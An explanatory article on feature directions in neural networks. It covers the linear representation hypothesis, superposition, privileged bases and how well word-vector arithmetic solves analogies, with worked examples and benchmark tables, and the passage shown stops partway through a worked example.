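# Feature directions in neural networks: word analogies, latent-space axes and neurons that recur across models

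## Neurons, directions and what counts as evidence

A feature direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal values that corresponds to a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural or a face is smiling. Much interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside networks, assumes that networks represent most properties this way.

The assumption grew out of three observations. Adding and subtracting word vectors, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to words, solves analogies. For example, king − man + woman lands near queen. Image generators produce a picture from a vector, and moving that vector in certain directions changes one recognisable attribute of the picture. Networks trained separately from different random weights end up with units that respond to the same thing, such as a curve at a particular angle.

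In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treated these results as something their theory of features had to explain, along with the fact that many units respond to several unrelated things. Their paper also popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

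### Vectors and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. A layer of 1,000 units therefore turns any input into a list of 1,000 numbers. We can treat this list as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

In a layer with only two units, an input might produce the vector h = (3, 4). A direction can be written as a vector of length 1, such as d = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of h and d multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, here 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Because d has length 1, this number is also the projection of h onto d, meaning how far h extends along d. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 4.8 / (5 × 1) = 0.96. It measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, regardless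 of their lengths, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite directions.

The first unit's activation is also a projection of the activation vector, this time onto (1, 0), and its value is 3. So a unit is one direction among infinitely many, and whether it deserves special attention depends on the layer.

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the layer's output is the sum

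x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where xᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present. Suppose that "plural" has the direction W₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and "animate" the perpendicular direction W₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). A word that is plural with strength 2 and animate with strength 1 gets the vector 2W₁ + W₂ = (1, 2). Projecting (1, 2) onto W₁ gives back 2, and projecting it onto W₂ gives back 1.

The features themselves can be complicated. A network may need many layers to compute whether a photograph shows a dog, because the answer isn't a weighted sum of pixel values. Only the step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear. The main theoretical reason to expect this linearity is that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums (dot products) of the previous layer's outputs. A single unit can therefore pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, while a feature in a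 curved arrangement would take several layers to extract. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that networks can use nonlinear representations. Their intuition is that these are generally inefficient, but they have not proved it.

Some features do not fit on a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports features that language models represent as circles in two dimensions, with the days of the week as the standard example. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add up and scale. He kept only the second claim. Under that definition, a circle of weekdays can still count as linear, provided that moving outwards from the origin changes the intensity of "Tuesday"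 and only moving around the circle changes the day. This change seems sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint about the weaker claim in general use, that some features are linear, because finding a nonlinear feature would not refute it.

### When single neurons are worth asking about

The coordinate axes of a space form its basis. Word vectors have no privileged basis, meaning that the choice of axes is arbitrary. Suppose the network next multiplies a word's vector v by a weight matrix A, giving Av. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M and replace A with AM⁻¹, the result is (AM⁻¹)(Mv) = Av, so the network behaves identically. Yet the coordinates of the word vectors have changed, so there is no reason to expect the seventeenth coordinate, say, to mean anything. One can still study directions in the space, for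 example by subtracting the vector of "man" from that of "woman".

Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit's value separately, so the argument fails for them. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by a quarter turn, it becomes (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Later weights cannot in general undo a rotation that happens before an elementwise nonlinearity. Such a layer has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues normally call a coordinate a "neuron" only in a basis of this kind. A privileged basis makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

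Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, checked this on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained all later ones, and then did the same with the next layer. Retraining failed to undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when they gave the frozen layers random weights.

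The argument with M should also apply to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so its coordinates should be arbitrary, but a few of them take values up to 20 times larger than the others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* using kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If each feature had a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The real value was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors at random. They ruled out the network's normalisation step as the cause and largely ruled out rounding errors. The remaining candidate was Adam,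 a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam is a plausible cause. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent yields the same model as without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

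A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Both units in the example above are polysemantic, because "plural" raises the first unit and "animate" lowers it, while both features raise the second. The layer has two features and two dimensions, but the features lie at an angle to the axes. A rotation would give each feature its own coordinate. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists this misalignment as the trivial way polysemantic neurons can arise. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, though people often take it as proof.

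The stronger possibility is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a plane can hold three feature directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features rarely occur together. It works much better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the interference between features can be small.

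Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave a toy network five artificial features of unequal importance and made it compress them into two numbers, then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a variant with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature if features were present at least half the time. When features were present only 5 to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

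Superposition is nonetheless the standard working explanation for polysemantic neurons in language models. It is also the reason researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, described the related interference in a network's weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

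### Four claims about a direction

Someone who reports a "plural direction" in a language model could mean that activations along the direction show whether a word is plural, that changing those activations changes the model's output (say, from "is" to "are"), that the direction is a single neuron, or that another network has the same direction. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, but each needs its own.

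**Reading a feature from a direction** requires a correlation between the activations and the feature. To test for one, researchers fit a linear function from activations to the feature, called a linear probe, and check it on fresh inputs. Lee and colleagues require that, for a given model, layer, feature and set of inputs, there exist weights W and an offset b such that W·(activation) + b predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. The result depends on each of these choices, including how the feature is defined. For example, a network that learned to play the board game Othello represented the board linearly in terms of "my piece" and "your piece", and probes for that distinction reached 99% accuracy. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75%, which on its own would look like evidence against a linear representation.

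Showing that a direction **changes the output** takes an intervention. A successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the information it finds, which may be a by-product. Researchers therefore change the activation along the direction, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes as expected for that feature. Engels and colleagues did this with their circles. In arithmetic that wraps around, as weekdays do, moving the activation along the circle shifted the model's answer predictably. A careful test also includes checking that unrelated properties of the output stay the same and trying random vectors of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network.

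**Equating a feature's direction with a neuron** requires comparing the neuron with other directions. Finding a common theme among the inputs that activate it most is not enough. *Intriguing properties of neural networks (2013)* looked for such themes in a classifier of handwritten digits, then repeated the procedure for random directions in the same layer, and the groups of images looked just as meaningful. Because the groups were judged by eye, this doesn't prove that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, but it does show that a plausible label is weak evidence that a neuron is special until the same procedure has been tried on random directions.

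**Finding the same direction in another network** also requires a baseline, as well as a definition of "the same". *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes cases where individual neurons match from cases where only groups of neurons span similar subspaces. Under either definition, picking the best match from thousands of candidates produces some high correlations by luck, so the matching and the scoring must use different inputs.

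In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another on some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on the rest. The average was 0.27. After a random rotation, which keeps all distances between activation vectors and scrambles only the axes, the average was still 0.25, so nearly all of the agreement came from the overall shape of the two spaces rather than from shared axes. The remaining gap of 0.02 appeared in every pair of models, so it is probably real. In a separate experiment, the gap was close to zero before training and grew as training went on. The best rotation they could find scored far higher than the original axes.

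Whether separately trained networks appear to share a basis can depend on the baseline. Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of separately trained image classifiers and found that, in all but the narrowest networks, trained pairs correlated less than pairs with random weights. They concluded that networks do not converge on one basis. *Soft Matching Distance (2023)* used rotated versions of similar classifiers as its baseline and found that the classifiers' axes aligned above chance. These results can both be true, because training may leave the axes of two networks more alike than a random rotation would, but still far from a one-to-one match.

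## Solving word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors

The best-known evidence for feature directions comes from word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that apple − apples is roughly the same vector as car − cars. Researchers call the difference between the vectors of two related words an offset. If all singular–plural pairs share one offset, subtracting it from the vector of a new singular noun should give a vector near that noun's plural, so addition and subtraction are enough to answer an analogy question, even though nobody trained the vectors for this task.

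### Learning word vectors from text

Mikolov and colleagues took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. A hidden layer s carries information about the sentence so far. At step t the network computes

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t))

w(t) is a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the current word. Multiplying U by this list gives one column of U, which is the word's vector. The function f maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and g turns the final scores into probabilities for the next word. Training adjusts U, W and V to raise the probability of the words that actually come next. Training uses no information about grammar or meaning beyond the text.

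One such network took about eight weeks to train on a single processor. Mikolov moved to Google, where Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed the nonlinear hidden layer altogether. They proposed two simpler models, which they later released as software called word2vec. The first, CBOW, predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The second, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. For a text of T words, skip-gram training maximises

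(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

where j runs over the positions up to c words before and after the current word. Every word has two vectors, v for its role as the current word and v′ for its role as a neighbour. The probability of neighbour o given word i is

p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · vᵢ)

The sum at the bottom covers the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words, so computing it at every step is impractical. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced log p(o | i) with an easier objective called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, one draws k random words n and maximises

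log σ(v′ₒ · vᵢ) + Σₙ log σ(−v′ₙ · vᵢ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This raises the dot product for words that occur near each other and lowers it for random pairs. They drew the random words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up 8 times as often. They also discarded most occurrences of very common words such as "the", because nearly every word occurs near "the" and the pairing carries little information. With 15 random words per pair, this cut training time from 97 to 36 minutes without lowering accuracy on analogies.

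Because skip-gram uses its vectors only in dot products, they have no privileged basis, and any meaning has to lie in directions.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from a table of how often each word occurs near each other word. Its designers, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that ratios in this table carry the useful information. In their corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam". For "water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish the two, the ratio was close to 1. They wanted the difference between two word vectors to encode such ratios, and since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, they fitted the vectors so that

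wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ counts how often word j occurs near word i, w and w̃ are again two sets of vectors, and the b terms are adjustable constants, one for each word in each set. The fit minimises the squared error and gives rare pairs less weight. GloVe was thus designed to have meaningful vector offsets, a property that was a surprise in the recurrent network and skip-gram.

### The arithmetic, step by step

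An analogy has the form a : a* :: b : b*, as in man : woman :: king : queen, where b* is the word to find. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the standard method the name 3CosAdd. It has four steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute y = b + a* − a.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to y.
4. Strike out a, a* and b, and answer with the highest-ranked word that is left.

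Step 4 may look like a technicality, but it has a large effect on scores.

Suppose that word vectors had just three coordinates, for person, royal and female:

- man = (1, 0, 0)
- woman = (1, 0, 1)
- king = (1, 1, 0)
- queen = (1, 1, 1)

Without scaling, king + woman − man = (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1), which is exactly queen. The offsets woman − man and queen − king are both (0, 0, 1), so the four words are the corners of a parallelogram.

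Scaling the vectors to length 1 distorts the parallelogram slightly. Woman becomes (0.71, 0, 0.71), king (0.71, 0.71, 0) and queen (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), while man stays the same. Now y is (0.41, 0.71, 0.71), which no longer points exactly at queen. Its cosine is still highest with queen, at 0.98, compared with 0.73 for king and for woman and 0.38 for man, so queen is still the answer. In general, 3CosAdd finds the right word, even without an exact parallelogram, if that word is nearer to y than every other word in the vocabulary, apart from the three it excludes.

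Real word vectors don't have labelled coordinates like these, but researchers can sometimes recover directions that behave similarly. *ICA Lens* (2026) applied independent component analysis, a statistical method for splitting data into independent sources, to the embedding layer of the language model Qwen 3.5 2B. Both "king" and "queen" activated a component labelled "Royal", and "queen" also strongly activated one labelled "Woman, Female". The two words also differed on components for their first letters, K and Q, so the real offset between them includes spelling as well as gender.

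### The 2013 experiment was mostly about grammar

The main test in the paper by Mikolov and colleagues at Microsoft had 8,000 grammatical questions, 1,000 for each of eight relations. They took 100 of the most frequent words in newspaper text from each of four classes: comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base-form verbs. They matched each word at random with five others from its class and turned the pairs into questions such as good : better :: rough : ?, year : years :: law : ? and see : saw :: return : ?.

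They trained the recurrent network on 320 million words of Broadcast News data, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. For comparison, they used the same data to produce vectors with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts into short vectors. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
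| LSA (best version) | 320 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Recurrent network | 320 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent network | 640 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Recurrent network, several combined | 1,600 | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent of the questions right, so 39.6% is far above chance, though the method still missed most of them. Part of the gap between 39.6% and 16.5% comes from the larger vectors. When both sets have 320 dimensions, the gap is 12 points, and about three quarters of that comes from verbs. Not every neural network produced vectors with this property. On a reduced set of 6,632 questions, 100-dimensional vectors from an earlier network by Collobert and Weston scored only 5.0%, while another group's 100-dimensional vectors scored 18.7%, about the same as the 80-dimensional recurrent vectors. Both of the older sets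 were trained on much less text.

A second test, SemEval-2012 Task 2, covered meaning. This public competition supplies word pairs that are meant to share a relation, and a system has to rank them by how well they exemplify it. For example, it has to judge how closely dish : bowl matches clothing : shirt. Over 69 relations, the vector method's average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.275, against 0.230 for the best earlier system. On the task's other measure, MaxDiff accuracy, it scored 41.8%, against 39.5%. The method achieved this without any training for the task, but a correlation of 0.275 is still weak.

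The abstract illustrated the male–female relation with the king and queen example. The example became famous, but none of the 8,000 questions tested that relation.

### The Google analogy set

The Google team wrote a broader test to go with word2vec, with 19,544 questions covering 14 relations. Five relations are semantic, and their 8,869 questions cover common capital cities, all capital cities, currencies, the states of American cities, and male and female family words such as brother and sister. The other nine are grammatical, with 10,675 questions on relations such as comparatives, past tenses and plurals. An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, so synonyms count as mistakes.

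The test is smaller than its number of questions suggests. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and then combined the pairs into questions. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) counted only 573 different pairs and 905 different words in the whole set. The questions are therefore far from independent, and one badly placed word vector can cause many errors.

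The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this set. The first three rows are from the Google team, and the last three are from Pennington and colleagues, who trained their own skip-gram vectors for comparison.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Training words | Semantic | Grammatical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
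| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Skip-gram, GloVe team's version | 300 | 6 billion | 73.0 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| GloVe | 300 | 6 billion | 77.4 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| GloVe | 300 | 42 billion | 81.9 | 69.3 | 75.0 |

The recurrent network did very badly on the semantic questions, and a shortage of text doesn't explain it. Skip-gram got 55% of them right when the Google team trained it on the same 320 million words with the same number of dimensions. GloVe's advantage over skip-gram is much smaller. It was 2.6 points when both used the same text, vocabulary, window and vector length, which is less than the difference in score between the two teams' skip-gram vectors trained on 6 billion words.

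A single example pair also gives a noisy estimate of a relation. Mikolov and colleagues found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage points. Some of the wrong answers were closely related to the question word, but not by the relation in the example. Given copper : Cu, the method returned "plutonium" for "uranium", and given Microsoft : Ballmer (then its chief executive), it returned "Yahoo" for "Google".

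Scores for this kind of vector have barely changed since. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on newer text and got 71.8% on the Google set, compared with 71.7% for the 2014 vectors. On Microsoft's 8,000 grammatical questions, the new vectors scored 59.4% and the old ones 61.4%. Research on analogies has largely shifted to the activations of language models. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that the arithmetic works better there in selected subspaces than on the raw vectors.

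### Three similarities instead of one offset

Levy and Goldberg showed that 3CosAdd can be described without mentioning offsets at all. Let every word vector have length 1, and let x be a candidate answer. The cosine between x and y = b + a* − a is

x · y / |y|

The length |y| is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and we can drop it. That leaves

x · y = x · b + x · a* − x · a

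Between vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine. So 3CosAdd picks the word x that maximises

cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a)

The method scores each word by adding its similarities to "king" and "woman" and subtracting its similarity to "man". In the toy example, queen scores 0.82 + 0.82 − 0.58 = 1.06, while king scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.71 = 0.79. The formula does not compare queen − king with woman − man, so a correct answer is weaker evidence for a shared offset than it first appears. The three similarities alone may be enough to produce it.

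The formula also explains a type of error. One large similarity can outweigh the other two terms. For London : England :: Baghdad : ?, Levy and Goldberg's vectors gave "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". These were the cosines for one of their two sets of vectors:

| Candidate | England | London | Baghdad | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
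| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is over 50% more similar to England than Mosul is, as one would expect of a country, but both numbers are tiny and the similarity to Baghdad decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying instead of adding. Their 3CosMul picks the x that maximises

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplication makes relative differences count, and Iraq wins. Cosines between neural word vectors can be negative, so for those they first map each cosine c to (c + 1)/2.

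### Count vectors solve analogies too

If three similarities are enough, the vectors may not have to come from a neural network. Levy and Goldberg built a second set of vectors directly from counts in English Wikipedia. Each coordinate stands for one context, such as the word "majesty" immediately before the target word. Its value is the positive pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the word and the context occur together than chance would predict. These vectors have hundreds of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero. Levy and Goldberg also trained 600-dimensional skip-gram vectors on the same text. The table gives the percentage of analogies solved correctly with each set of vectors, including results for a method they called PairDirection, which compares only the directions of offsets.

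| Method | Vectors | Microsoft set (8,000) | Google set | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | Skip-gram | 54.0 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| 3CosAdd | Sparse counts | 29.0 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
| 3CosMul | Skip-gram | 59.1 | 66.7 | 38.7 |
| 3CosMul | Sparse counts | 56.8 | 68.2 | 38.4 |
| PairDirection | Skip-gram | 9.3 | 14.5 | 44.8 |
| PairDirection | Sparse counts | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45.2 |

With 3CosMul, the count vectors roughly matched skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg concluded that neural training preserves patterns already present in the counts and doesn't discover new ones. I would draw a slightly narrower conclusion, because with 3CosAdd the count vectors scored 18 to 25 points below skip-gram on the two larger tests.

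One advantage of the count vectors is that people can read their coordinates. To find out what "woman" and "queen" share, Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and looked at the largest products. The top contexts were mostly women's names, many of them royal, such as Ketevan and Adeliza. For "yen" and "ruble", they included "devalue" and "banknote". The apparent single direction for gender or currency in dense vectors therefore corresponds to many small overlaps in context in the count vectors.

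The two kinds of vectors were good at different relations. With 3CosMul, the count vectors got 93% of the questions about all the world's capitals right, against 78% for skip-gram, but skip-gram did better on family words, at 76% against 60%. Both did badly on currencies, at 11% for the count vectors and 15% for skip-gram. Many mistakes came from giving the same default word as the answer to many questions. Skip-gram wrongly answered "Fresno" 82 times in the questions about cities and states, and such repeated answers made up 39% of its errors.

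Later studies have not consistently reproduced the advantage of 3CosMul. Pennington and colleagues reported that it did worse than 3CosAdd in almost all their experiments. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on BATS, a later analogy set. Word2vec scored 32.3% with 3CosAdd and 31.0% with 3CosMul, while GloVe scored 34.8% with 3CosAdd and 34.5% with 3CosMul. Some newer embedding models did slightly better with 3CosMul.

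PairDirection is the most literal test of a shared direction. It picks the x that maximises cos(x − b, a* − a), so it ignores how far x is from b. In the unscaled toy coordinates, a word at (1, 0, 10) would be extremely female and not royal at all. Its offset from king is (0, −1, 10), whose cosine with woman − man is 0.995, almost as high as queen's 1, so a little noise in the vectors could rank it above queen. 3CosAdd would give the same word a cosine of only 0.63.

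This explains why PairDirection failed when it had to search a whole vocabulary but did best on SemEval, where the candidate pairs are already related and only the direction has to be judged. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's paper described only the other method, but they confirmed to Levy and Goldberg that they had used PairDirection for their SemEval result. In the comparison by Mahajan and colleagues, PairDirection scored lowest for all thirteen models, with 12.0% for word2vec and 15.2% for GloVe. Most of the success on open-vocabulary analogies therefore depends on the answer being close to the question words, as well as in the right direction from one of them.

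## What the word analogy test measures

3CosAdd rewards closeness to the question words, so a high score may depend little on the offset a* − a. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) measured how much of the score remains when the offset is removed or reversed.

### Solving analogies without the offset

Linzen trained skip-gram vectors on English web pages and Wikipedia and ran them on the Google set. Alongside 3CosAdd he tried three simpler rules, which also exclude the question words:

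- answer with the word closest to b, ignoring both a and a*
- answer with the word closest to a* + b, ignoring a
- answer with the word closest to b − (a* − a), which moves in the wrong direction

For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of b scored 70%. Given banana : bananas :: dog : ?, this rule ignores the first pair and picks the word closest to "dog". Even moving in the wrong direction scored 45%. A good score on plurals therefore shows mainly that the singular and plural of a noun have similar vectors. The simple rules did badly on superlatives such as bad : worst, so success there is better evidence for an offset. 3CosAdd beat the simple rules on every relation. It scored 60% overall, about 36 points more than the nearest neighbour of b and 29 points more than the rule that ignores a.

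When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the word nearest to b + a* − a was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. So without a rule excluding those words, the arithmetic almost never gives the right word. Linzen grants that any sensible person would exclude them too. But he objects that the rule comes from the solver and not from the vectors, so a score that depends on it is weak evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

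He also reversed the questions. If Greece − Athens equals Iraq − Baghdad, then Athens − Greece equals Baghdad − Iraq, so the method should work equally well in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and it fell most for American cities and their states, from 69% to 17%. No single offset could fit this relation exactly, because two cities in the same state would then need identical vectors. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has only one capital. Across relations, the change in 3CosAdd's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule, which doesn't use the offset.

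Comparing scores with those of the simple rules can also change which vectors look best. Linzen tested vectors trained with context windows of two, five and ten words on each side. The two-word vectors had the lowest 3CosAdd score, at 53%, compared with 58% for the ten-word vectors. But their score was 42 points above that of the nearest-neighbour rule, compared with 33 points for the ten-word vectors, so the two-word vectors gave the most evidence for consistent offsets.

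### Accuracy falls with distance

The Google set has few relations, and most of them are easy ones. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), released in 2016, covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, or 98,000 questions. It has ten relations of each of four types:

- **Inflectional** relations link grammatical forms of a word, as in student : students.
- **Derivational** relations link a word to one built from it, as in create : recreate.
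- **Encyclopedic** relations need knowledge of the world, as in Athens : Greece or actor : actress.
- **Lexicographic** relations are the kind a thesaurus lists, as in sofa : couch or clean : dirty.

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) ran 3CosAdd on BATS with the published GloVe vectors. 3CosAdd solved 59.5% of the inflectional questions, 26.3% of the encyclopedic ones, 10.2% of the lexicographic ones and 8.2% of the derivational ones.

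They then sorted the questions by the cosine similarity between the starting word, b, and the answer, b*. 3CosAdd solved 1.3% of the questions with a cosine below 0.1, 17.3% of those between 0.4 and 0.5, 56.2% between 0.6 and 0.7, and 85.5% between 0.8 and 0.9. More than 60% of the questions had a cosine below 0.5, where the method mostly fails. Word2vec vectors gave the same pattern. No set of vectors could solve this problem by placing all related words close together, because every word takes part in a great many relations.

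This correlation doesn't establish that distance alone causes the failures. Inflected forms are both close together and fairly regular, so a sample of close pairs is also a sample of regular ones. Rogers and colleagues avoid this problem in another example by keeping b and b* fixed. They asked for "remarry" ten times, starting from "marry" and changing only the example pair. Apply : reapply gave the right answer, but the method returned "marries" with appear : reappear, "marrying" with adjust : readjust, and "fiancée" with acquire : reacquire. The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the offsets for "re-" must differ from verb to verb.

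The exclusion rule also makes some questions impossible. For snow : white :: sugar : ?, the right answer is "white", which the rule excludes. Other questions have no single right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example of trout : river :: lion : ?, where "den", "savanna" and "zoo" are all defensible.

### A failed analogy doesn't show that a relation is missing

The test can also miss a relation that the vectors represent well, as Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) showed in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*. The offset of a single example pair is noisy because it includes any peculiarity of the two words, such as "queen" also being the name of a band.

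They tried two methods that learn from many pairs. The first, 3CosAvg, averages the offsets of the example pairs, as Mikolov and colleagues had done with ten pairs. The second, LRCos, turns the analogy into a different question. Instead of asking what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan, it looks for a word that belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is close to France. It works in three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate the known answers (Tokyo, Beijing and so on) from the source words and some random words.
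2. For each candidate x, take the classifier's probability that x belongs to the answer class.
3. Multiply this probability by the cosine between x and b, and answer with the word that has the highest product.

For each question, both methods learned from 48 of the relation's 50 pairs. The table gives the percentage of BATS questions solved with skip-gram vectors.

| Relation type | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
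|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivational | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

LRCos scored four times as high as 3CosAdd on derivational relations, so the vectors held information about them that 3CosAdd missed. A low 3CosAdd score is therefore poor evidence that a relation is absent. LRCos helps less with synonyms, which don't form a class of their own.

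Part of LRCos's gain comes from having 48 examples instead of one. 3CosAvg has the same 48 and gains much less, so the rest must come from the change of method. The classifier in LRCos is a linear probe, so its success shows that a direction for "capital city" exists, but the method picks the right capital by its closeness to France. It doesn't test whether the same vector offset leads from each country to its capital.

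Some of 3CosAdd's mistakes came from words with two meanings. Given lion : pride :: bird : ?, it produced "ambition" instead of "flock", because "pride" has only one vector for both of its meanings.

### Splitting the score into three parts

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separated the question of whether the test is any good from the question of whether word vectors contain regular offsets. Critics had tended to treat the two as one. They began by breaking the test score into its components.

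Write oₐ for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. The method computes y = b + oₐ, and the right answer's score is proportional to y · b*. Multiplying out gives

y · b* = b · b* + oₐ · b*

Since b* = b + o_b, the last term splits again:

y · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

The first term, b · b*, is the within-pair similarity, or how close the answer b* is to its paired word b. The second, oₐ · o_b, is how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The third doesn't contain b*, so it is the same for every candidate answer.

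Take an example in three dimensions:

- b = (1, 0, 0)
- b* = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- oₐ = a* − a = (−0.2, 0.2, 0.57)

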